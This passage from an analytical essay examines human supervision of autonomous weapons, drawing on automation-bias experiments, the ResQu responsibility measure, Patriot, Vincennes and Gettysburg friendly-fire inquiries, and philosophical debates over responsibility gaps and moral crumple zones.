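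Deferring to a machine can be reasonable rather than biased. Suppose a weapon misidentifies one object in 1,000, and its supervisor doubts 90 per cent of the wrong identifications and 5 per cent of the correct ones. In 1,000 identifications, the supervisor will have about 51 doubts, of which only about one will be justified. A sensible person would learn to ignore them. On the harvest night, when 400 identifications in 1,000 are wrong, about 92 per cent of the doubts would be justified. But a supervisor who had reasonably learned to ignore doubts would need to know that conditions had changed before taking them seriously.

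Approving attacks out of habit is little better than pressing a button whenever a light comes on, which is Article 36's example of a person being in the loop without real control. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American delegation to the CCW's expert group, which likewise saw little judgement in an operator "only reflexively pressing a button".

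In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how people use such advice by having about 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft. Participants used the shape of each aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they saw a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds.

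After participants answered, most received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right. In some rounds participants received no advice.

In Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model, the probability of people switching their answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, rose to a peak of 25 per cent as background increased, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. They measured background with a combined score for knowledge, familiarity and experience. They interpret the pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. If they are right,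 a short introductory course on AI could make some operators more likely to defer to it.

However, switching is not necessarily a mistake. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who can hardly do the task has good reason to follow advice from a well-tested system. It was therefore at least partly sensible for people who got every practice round wrong to switch more often after AI advice (more than 25 per cent of the time) than those who got every round right (18 per cent).

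Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public on the grounds that fairly junior personnel would do this kind of work, and they see no reason why such personnel would perform differently. But military operators practise identification for much longer than five rounds, and they know that a mistake could kill someone. A public sample can show how people tend to use advice on an unfamiliar task, but a trained crew might make the same error more or less often.

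*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports a follow-up experiment from May 2025, which gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy. The cadets were compared with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent.

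These percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right. In a separate analysis of wrong advice only, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. That analysis adjusted for practice scores, AI background, age and sex. Cadets also responded more to the adviser's description. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when they read that it was still being tested, while the matched public sample switched at almost the same rate in both cases.

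Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would suggest that military education does not reduce algorithm aversion. That figure may be misleading, because many of the apparent rejections may have come from cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. They say they included only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four of nine conditions, would produce about 524 easy trials with advice, and the analysis includes 516. It therefore seems to cover nearly all of them, including those in which the advice matched the first answer.

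The cadets' better results may come from their training, the kind of people West Point admits, or the three years between the surveys, when AI tools became much more common. The experiment also tested only errors of commission. A person supervising a weapon that attacks by itself is at least as likely to make an error of omission, failing to intervene, because a weapon that misidentifies a harvester with high confidence gives no warning.

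### Acting in time

A simple time budget shows how little time may remain for a human decision. Suppose a missile is 60 seconds from a ship when radar first detects it:

- The radar and software need 20 seconds to build a reliable track of its path.
- The interceptor needs 25 seconds to reach it.
- The crew therefore has 60 − 20 − 25 = 15 seconds to decide.

In those 15 seconds, someone must read the display, consider whether the object might be an airliner or a friendly aircraft, and press a button. If five missiles arrive together, the crew has an average of three seconds for each. A single missile flying twice as fast would arrive in 30 seconds. If the other times stayed the same, the crew would have to launch 15 seconds before getting a reliable track, and no amount of training would make time for a human decision.

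The supervisor's place in the loop determines what happens when time runs out, but not how much time there is. With a human in the loop, the interceptor launches only if the supervisor approves, so the missile may hit the ship if the supervisor hesitates. With a human on the loop, the interceptor launches unless the supervisor cancels it, so the interceptor may destroy an airliner if the supervisor hesitates.

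Attackers often have more time than defenders. A commander who plans to strike a parked vehicle can usually wait an hour for better information. A loitering munition can circle while an operator looks again, if it has enough fuel and the target stays where it is. The lack of time in missile defence therefore does not justify removing human decisions from every kind of attack.

The supervisor of a remote weapon also depends on a communication link. If video arrives two seconds late, a vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres an hour has already moved 33 metres from where the supervisor sees it. If jamming cuts the link, the supervisor cannot act at all. In the opening illustration, if the link worked 80 per cent of the time when the supervisor needed it, the chance of a successful intervention would fall from 21 to about 17 per cent. The drop could be larger, because an enemy who disguises vehicles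 to fool a weapon's software is also likely to jam its link.

Calling a weapon "supervised" doesn't show what it will do if jamming cuts the link to its supervisor. A weapon that needs approval for each attack will hold fire, unless it switches mode like the loitering munition described earlier. One that attacks unless somebody stops it will carry on, and the supervisor can no longer veto its attacks.

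### How much the supervisor contributes

The intervention chain describes what happens after the weapon makes a mistake, not how much a person contributes to its decisions on average. For the latter, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a measure based on information theory in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. It is the share of the uncertainty about an outcome that remains once the automation's output is known.

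In their notation, Y is the automation's classification of an object as target or non-target, X is the person's decision to engage or abort, and Z is the action that follows. H(Z) is the entropy of Z, a measure in bits of how uncertain the outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. H(Z/Y) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who knows Y. The person's share of responsibility is:

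- Resp(Z) = H(Z/Y) / H(Z)

In Douer and Meyer's example of an autonomous weapon, the weapon always carries out the person's decision, so Z is the same as X:

- Resp(Z) = H(X/Y) / H(X) = (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) / H(X)

Here H(X,Y) is the joint uncertainty about X and Y. The share is 0 if the person always does what the software recommends, because Y then determines X, and 1 if the person's decisions have no statistical connection with the recommendations.

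To calculate the share, Douer and Meyer need to know how well the person and the software can tell targets from other objects. They express this ability as d′, the distance between the average readings for the two kinds of object, measured in standard deviations. A larger d′ means the readings overlap less, which leads to fewer mistakes. They find that an ideally rational person who has the final say on every attack still has a share below 20 per cent when the software's d′ is more than twice the person's and both give the same weights to mistakes.

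*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) illustrates the calculation with a laboratory experiment. Students played a factory inspector who had to reject defective items, which made up 40 per cent of the total. A classification system showed a red light for a suspected defect and a green light otherwise. The system had a d′ of 2.3 and classified 87 per cent of items correctly. Some of the students had a d′ of only 1 and would have classified about 69 per cent correctly on their own. The payoffs penalised a missed defect more than a wrongly rejected item.

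An ideal inspector with those abilities would combine both sources of information as follows:

- The light is red for 42.5 per cent of items. The inspector rejects about 98.1 per cent of these, and about 1.3 per cent of the items with a green light.
- Overall, the inspector rejects about 42.4 per cent of items, so H(X) ≈ 0.983 bits.
- Once the colour of the light is known, little uncertainty remains, and H(X/Y) ≈ 0.116 bits.
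- Resp(Z) ≈ 0.116 / 0.983 ≈ 0.12, or 12 per cent.

In the first experiment, with 60 students, those with lower ability took on a share of 46 per cent when they used the accurate system, more than the ideal inspector would have. In a second experiment, with 30 students, the share was 43 per cent. The extra involvement made their decisions worse. Their combined performance in the first experiment was equivalent to a d′ of 2.0, so they would have done better by just following the lights.

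Douer and Meyer also asked the students to rate how much they had contributed, on a scale from 1 to 7. The students with lower ability gave themselves an average of 2.5 with the accurate system and 4.3 with a less accurate one. Across the six combinations of student and system in the two experiments, average felt responsibility had a correlation of 0.94 with average measured responsibility. Students therefore knew when they were contributing more or less, although six averages are few and the correlation does not show that they knew their actual percentage. How responsible they felt depended more on their opinion of the system's quality than on their actual contribution.

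If weapon operators respond similarly, those who approve an excellent recogniser's recommendations will feel little responsibility for the attacks. They may be right on an ordinary night. During the harvest, the recogniser performs badly and the operator's contribution matters much more, but an operator who still thinks highly of the recogniser has no reason to feel more responsible.

The measure has serious limits as a guide to control. An operator who ignored the software and tossed a coin would have a share of 100 per cent, because the coin toss does not depend on the software's output. Suppose instead that the software recommends attack half the time and is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, and that a careful supervisor overrides only the wrong ones. The supervisor's share is only about 1 per cent, even though those overrides may save every civilian the weapon would have killed.

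The ResQu model also assumes that conditions stay statistically stable. Because it leaves out time, it can give the same score to a human in the loop and a human on the loop, even though the two differ greatly when only 15 seconds are available. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be misleading and futile. Their results show that having the final say is not enough for control. A supervisor with a low score may still be useful, however, because the score is an average and reveals little about rare, serious errors in new conditions.

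### When supervisors catch errors

Supervisors are most useful when they have information the software lacks. If a recogniser relies on heat and engine noise, an operator with ordinary video may see that the vehicle is a harvester, and someone calling from the nearest village may explain why so many harvesters are out at night. In the opening illustration, if better information raised the chances of noticing a fault and of judging it correctly to 90 per cent each, the overall chance of success would rise from 21 to about 41 per cent. If the attack could also wait, so that the chance of acting in time rose to 90 per cent, the overall chance would be about 73 per cent.

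A second supervisor helps for the same reason, but only if that person sees different information. Two people who each stop 21 per cent of mistakes would together stop about 38 per cent if their failures were independent. If both see the same misleading icon, the second may catch almost no additional mistakes.

People also rely more on their own judgement when they can tell that a system is set to different priorities from theirs. In Douer and Meyer's second experiment, one system was set to miss as few defects as possible, even if it flagged many sound items. It showed a red light for about 80 per cent of items, and only about half of those were defective. The students' share rose to 85 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for an equally sensitive system whose settings matched their own priorities. This suggests that a crew will check a recogniser more actively if they know its designers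 set it to flag anything that might be a tank. But the crew will also have many more false targets to reject, and could make a mistake with any of them.

The West Point results make it plausible that training helps, but we cannot tell from them which part of the training matters. Bainbridge's argument supports both regular manual practice and exercises in which the automation fails without warning. Such exercises can keep a crew alert to possible errors but cannot cover every fault, so the crew also needs practice at recognising that something is strange before knowing what it is.

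A lower workload gives people more time to check. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch their answers after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, which made it more reasonable to rely on advice, so the increase does not measure the effect of pressure alone. But too low a workload makes vigilance a problem again, because a person who supervises a single weapon and has nothing else to do may notice less than someone who identifies some of the targets personally.

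A forced delay can prevent a reflexive approval if the supervisor uses it to check something. Participants in the aircraft experiments had to give their own answer before they saw the machine's, which may have made them defer to it less. A weapon's controls could likewise have the operator identify the object before showing the software's label. According to Kahn and colleagues, research on automation bias supports designs that make people engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently. They warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

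An operator would learn little from looking at the same label for 30 seconds, and a ship's crew with 15 seconds to decide could not wait that long. Before a planned attack on a stationary vehicle, a delay of several minutes may do no harm and would give the operator time to find out who its driver is.

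## What air defence accidents show

Air defence crews have supervised automatic weapons in combat for decades, and official inquiries have examined several of their worst mistakes. No other type of autonomous weapon has as full a public record of what the machine displayed, what the crew believed and who fired.

The armed forces involved ran or commissioned most of the inquiries, and they withheld a good deal of information. There have also been few accidents, and when a crew correctly overrules its software, usually no one writes a report. The cases can therefore show how human control fails, but not how often.

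### How Patriot came to fire automatically

Patriot is a U.S. Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. A human is in the loop in its semi-automatic mode and on the loop in its automatic mode. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, tells its history in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

According to Hawley, engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an early 1970s system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, where friendly aircraft fly and radar tracks are often ambiguous. Early studies found its software too brittle for that environment, so when the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

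In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched Patriot to automatic against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. Hawley heard anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down, and the Army came out of the war confident in the automatic mode. It then gave operators less training and staffed crews with less experienced people. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of the likely consequences, but by his account it persuaded nobody.

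### The Tornado

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries defended troops against ballistic missiles. They were not generally assigned to shoot down aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March (still 22 March in Britain), a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the crew of a nearby Patriot battery saw on their display the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The battery sent an electronic query through its "identification friend or foe" (IFF) system, to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically, and got no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, and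 the missile killed both men in the Tornado, whom Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710* names as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

A minute is four times as long as the ship's crew had in the earlier time budget, but the Patriot crew had little with which to check the display. The British board found several reasons:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.
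- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning.
- Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment.
- The battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and did not have the wider picture of the airspace.

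The board thought the poor connection might also explain why the battery lacked the unencrypted codes, so the missing communications suite may have weakened two safeguards.

The board also found that the Tornado would probably have survived if the crew had waited, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting was also risky, because if the symbol had been correct, a missile would have been heading for the crew's own radar. A general instruction to hesitate would therefore have been a poor remedy. Better information would have helped the crew whether the symbol was right or wrong.

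### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired again. Hawley explains that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

In early April, radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor approached the supposed target, it switched on its seeker, found no ballistic missile, and homed in on a nearby U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* mentions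 his death.

Hawley gives no timings, but once a launcher was ready, the automatic mode needed no further human decision to fire. An operator could have intervened only by aborting the missile in flight. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit the F/A-18.

The commanders' precaution was supposed to strengthen human control, but it had created a new way to fire by mistake. The director's order would have prepared the launchers in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it amounted to an order to attack, which makes the episode a military example of mode confusion.

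### Unexamined trust and rote drills

After the war, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment when their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He wanted the Army Research Laboratory to find out what had gone wrong, and Hawley took part in the study.

Hawley concludes that the Army trusted the system naively, did not prepare its crews to oversee it, and failed to see that supervising an automatic weapon is a different job from operating one by hand. Training was too short and aimed mainly at certifying crews for duty. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised it for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley argues that such drills make operators brittle in the same way as the software, because both can handle only the cases that somebody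 wrote down for them. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even with the crew at the controls.

Hawley had a personal stake in this explanation because he had predicted trouble in 1992, but others reached similar conclusions. The British board found that the Patriot crew's training had covered generic threats but not the threats specific to Iraq or how to identify false alarms. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, found that the operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The panel published a summary, but its full report is classified.

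The board's figures also help explain why this trust was misplaced. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, so two of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were mistakes. Yet this was only about one mistake per 20,000 sorties. With around 60 batteries deployed, the board estimated that there were millions of possible encounters between a battery and a friendly aircraft.

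If Iraq had fired 900 ballistic missiles instead of nine, and Patriot had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, only about 0.2 per cent of its engagements would have been wrong. A crew would then have had good reason to trust a missile symbol, even though the software would have been no better at telling aircraft from missiles. To judge how far to believe an alarm, a crew needs to know how many real threats and friendly aircraft are in the sky, as well as how good the software is. Those numbers change from war to war. The board therefore called Patriot's procedures and software a poor match for this war, although they would be needed against heavy missile attacks.

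It still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. To address friendly fire, it recommended more operator involvement and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

Hawley is less sure that people can follow that recommendation. He thinks humans are very poor at sustained monitoring and calls it unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He also thinks crews need high levels of automation against a large salvo, because trying to approve every shot would overwhelm them. The two positions are compatible if "more control" means giving operators more points at which they can influence an engagement, which telling them to watch the same screen more carefully would not do. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode had few such points.

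### The Vincennes

Human decisions can also go wrong when the machine's data are correct. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air airliner took off from Bandar Abbas. Some of the crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. Aegis, the combat system linking the ship's radar, computers and missiles, had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing. The captain ordered the crew to fire, and two missiles destroyed the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

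The official American investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. It attributed the misreading largely to stress and to what it called "scenario fulfillment", in which crew members who expected an attack unconsciously distorted the data to fit that expectation. The displays did not help, because the large screens did not show altitude and an operator had to compare successive figures on a small readout to tell whether an aircraft was climbing.

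Patriot's crews trusted incorrect information from their system. The crew of the Vincennes shot down an airliner after overlooking Aegis's correct measurement of its height. A rule that a person must decide to fire would not have saved the airliner, because a person did decide. The case also does not show that an automatic system would have spared it, because the crew, not Aegis, had to work out what the aircraft was.

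### The Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024, during a campaign against the Houthi movement in Yemen, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at U.S. Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. Both people in that jet ejected just before the missile exploded, and survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. The crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation, which was published with many redactions in December 2025.

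Much of the identification equipment was unreliable. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' findings that the ship's IFF had failed intermittently in several ways and that Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was noticeably degraded. A helicopter landing had also forced the ship to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before it fired, and the radar aircraft overhead was having problems too. The crew members on watch did not know that the IFF was not working, so they took the lack of a friendly identification as evidence about the jets rather than as a sign of faulty equipment.

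The ship had also had little practice with its carrier strike group, having operated with it for only seven of the 45 days before the accident. It coordinated the group's air defence but took no part in planning that day's strikes. One official told investigators that two days of group training had left no time to find out what did not work and try something else. That night, aircraft that had finished their strikes took on air defence duties at short notice, and people on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

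The investigators blamed the commanding officer most. They found that he had low situational awareness, that his team could not help him regain it, and that his decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the investigators also faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, not voicing concerns and relying too much on the ship's technology. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the total risk building up in the strike group.

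On the Gettysburg, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. Both of the ship's missiles were in the air within about a minute, so by the time an order could have come, only luck and a pilot's manoeuvres had saved the second jet. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a system can do before a human corrects it. It describes a human in the loop as a natural fail-safe, because a person can halt a faulty system before it does more damage. On the Gettysburg, however, people decided to fire and still did not stop after the first mistake.

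U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the accident to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. It omits the IFF and Link 16 faults covered in the investigation. Navy officials discussed the equipment openly with reporters, so the Navy was not hiding the faults, but anyone who read only the summary would conclude that the problem lay entirely with people.

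### Who answered for it and what changed

The inquiries differed in whom they held responsible, and the armed forces made different changes afterwards.

| Case | Held responsible | People and training | Equipment, software and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Crew errors under stress; nobody faced discipline | The Navy began research on decisions under stress | Reviewers called for displays that show altitude more clearly |
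| Tornado, 2003 | No individual; the British board listed factors in equipment, rules, training and planning | Later Patriot training covered similar incidents | Commanders put launchers on standby; British commanders recommended an IFF check after take-off and a cockpit warning for every IFF failure |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A U.S. Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director | Instructors taught crews to question the system's classifications | The Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence; the Army added oversight of engagements |
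| Gettysburg, 2024 | Mainly the commanding officer, with failings at several levels | The Navy relieved him in January 2025 and started 15 training initiatives | The Navy spent over $55 million on correcting Aegis faults |

The two inquiries into the Patriot accidents assigned blame differently. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its rules of engagement and that no single cause was to blame for the loss of the Tornado. The American board singled out the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch, which it believed he had enough evidence to do. Hawley attributes that judgement to hindsight bias and considers the reprimand unwarranted, because both crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

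The Navy replaced the Gettysburg's captain more quickly than it repaired the systems his crew relied on. A Navy official told The War Zone that the IFF software problem existed "across the board", not only on cruisers. Another captain could have encountered it on another ship. The Navy later fixed the software, which it might not have done if it had only replaced the captain.

Changing the rules of engagement was also quick, but Hawley explains that the new rule in effect took Patriot out of the war, because a crew often cannot get permission from the Air Force in the short time before a ballistic missile lands. Nobody died as a result, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The Air Force still held that authority in 2017.

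Some faults went unfixed despite repeated warnings. In 2005 the Defense Science Board noted that the military's encrypted IFF had performed badly in many exercises before the war, and said it was puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it. Two decades later an IFF failure contributed to the Gettysburg accident. The equipment and the technical cause were different, but again some people knew about the problem before the missile was fired, and the information did not reach the people who had to decide.

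### Whether the standard of control has already fallen

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study that catalogues the automated and autonomous features of air defence systems, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue more broadly that routine practice has already lowered the standard of human control. They examine the Vincennes and Patriot cases and two more recent airliner disasters: Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, which killed 298 people, and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020, which killed 176. On their view, armed forces have been settling what control should mean through their use of existing weapons, while diplomats are still negotiating the question.

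Patriot's history fits their claim well. The Army told crews in 1984 not to use the automatic mode, but by 2003 automatic operation was normal. No one had formally decided that less human control was acceptable. Hawley adds that American air and missile defences operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody clearly defined. In his experience, officials said a system met the requirement even if that meant little more than "having a warm body" at the controls.

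The case for a general decline in human control is weaker. The people on the Vincennes had the final decision in 1988 and misused it, so earlier human control was also flawed. Control over Patriot became tighter, but only after three deaths in 2003. Missile defence may also be a poor guide to what states will accept elsewhere, because attackers usually have more time to decide. Bode and Watts still give good reason to worry about precedent, because a government that can describe a minimally informed Patriot operator as exercising human control can describe the operator of a searching munition the same way.

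### Accidents averted, and older software

These cases are weak evidence about how often automatic air defence saves people. At an expert meeting recorded in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a speaker described C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases. Commanders switch it on for limited periods and can switch it off at any time, and operators keep its computer updated with the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft. The speaker knew of no reports of collateral damage in 11 years. Another speaker said that Israel's Iron Dome stopped almost 90 per cent of its targets but had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as possible threats.

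Researchers cannot judge whether automatic fire kills more people than it saves, because nobody knows how many people those rockets would have killed or how many friendly aircraft a less automated crew would have shot down. Near misses are also hard to count, because a crew that cancels a launch in time may never learn whether the target was friendly.

The software in these accidents was also older than the image recognisers on newer weapons. Patriot classified objects by rules that people had written, so the British board could identify which criteria a descending Tornado had met and recommend narrower ones. If Patriot had used a learned recogniser, the board would have had no written rule to correct.

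Patriot's behaviour was hard to foresee even though its rules were readable. Hawley reports that tests of later software upgrades still produced incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script and crews faced situations outside their training.

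## What happens when the operator is blamed

The air defence inquiries reached different conclusions about who deserved blame for similar mistakes. Some philosophers argue that nobody deserves blame for an accident if the weapon is autonomous enough. If they are right, an army that punishes the operator is being unjust, and it may also fail to fix the cause of the accident.

### The responsibility gap

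Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, set out the problem for machines in general. His argument has four steps:

- People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose what to do.
- With an ordinary machine, the manual passes control from the maker to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the owner is responsible. If it explodes, the maker is.
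- A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict everything it will do.
- For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

Matthias imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the company. The lift had adjusted its own settings since installation, so the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay.

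The argument applies most directly to machines that keep learning. If engineers freeze a munition's software before launch, the software no longer changes its own rules, but a version of the problem remains because no manual can list every object that a neural network will label as a tank.

Matthias is less convincing about risk. He says that knowing how often a machine goes wrong does not help settle who is responsible, because a statistic is no guarantee against error. But gunners are responsible for where they fire, even though they cannot say exactly where each shell will land.

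Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about weapons. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. It has not malfunctioned, and its orders were clear. Sparrow reasons as follows:

- A war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
- The designers cannot, unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyers of the risk, and a system built to make its own choices may make some that they could neither predict nor control.
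- The commanding officer cannot, once the machine really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders no longer determine what it does.
- The machine cannot, because it does not suffer, so nothing anyone did to it would count as punishment.
- It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow defends the first premise by appealing to respect for the enemy. He argues that killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents that nobody is to blame for. But he considers a weapon unacceptable if its users typically cannot find anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.

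In "Killer Robots", Robert Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Child soldiers make enough of their own decisions that their commanders do not fully control them, but the children understand too little to bear the guilt themselves.

Sparrow's conclusion covers fewer weapons than his paper's title suggests. He thought the autonomous weapons of his day were still comparable to artillery, whose users accept that some shells will go astray. By his standard, a drone that flies a set route and looks for propane tanks is probably also comparable to artillery.

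### Accepted risks and shared responsibility

A commander who launches an unpredictable weapon knowingly accepts a risk that it will kill the wrong people, and is responsible for that choice whatever the weapon does afterwards.

Courts differ on whether accepting the risk of a violation is enough for a conviction. Paola Gaeta, a law professor, told the ICRC's 2016 expert meeting that the International Criminal Court requires proof that an officer intended a violation or knew for certain that one would occur. But Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges its member states to criminalise "wilful" attacks on civilians, and the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted "wilful" to include accepting the risk. National courts could apply that lower standard.

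In the harvest example, a commander who knew of the weapon's weakness might be guilty under the lower standard. If nobody had discovered the weakness, the commander could have accepted only the general risk of unknown faults, which exists with nearly every weapon.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept what they call "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machines do. Volunteering to take the consequences removes some of the unfairness, but it does not make the person guilty. A parent may reasonably agree to pay for any window a child breaks, but nobody would think it fair to imprison the parent for the child's crimes.

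Several people can also share responsibility. An engineer may have left farm vehicles out of the tests, an official may have approved too wide an area, and a commander may have ignored reports of an early harvest. Each is responsible for a lapse, even though none controlled the outcome alone. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, the philosopher Michael Robillard rejects the arguments of Sparrow and others as incoherent. He argues that a machine that makes genuine decisions must bear some responsibility for them, and that if it makes none, responsibility stays with the people who built and used it.

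These replies narrow the gap considerably for existing weapons. It remains when everyone took reasonable care and the weapon still killed civilians in a way nobody foresaw. The state may owe the victims compensation in such a case, but punishing any individual would be unfair.

### The moral crumple zone

People may blame someone even when nobody had enough control to deserve it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish studied accidents with automated systems, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she named the human operators' position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects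 the technology's reputation.

An abstract of her work published by the University of Miami School of Law describes the conditions that lead to this. Companies and armies promise that a human in the loop can always overrule the machine, but in practice several people and systems share control. The public and the courts still look for an individual to blame, and the operator is the easiest to find, especially if the operator had formal authority to intervene. Few people outside the organisation know who chose the training data or set the alarm threshold.

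An operator who is blamed for an accident may have been careless, but the accident may also have causes the operator could not correct, such as flaws in a company's software or safety culture. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators also found that Uber's engineers had not designed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and they criticised the company's safety culture. One prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. Others charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

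Blame does not always end up with the operator. Nobody faced discipline over the Vincennes, although people had made the fatal mistake.

### How people assign blame

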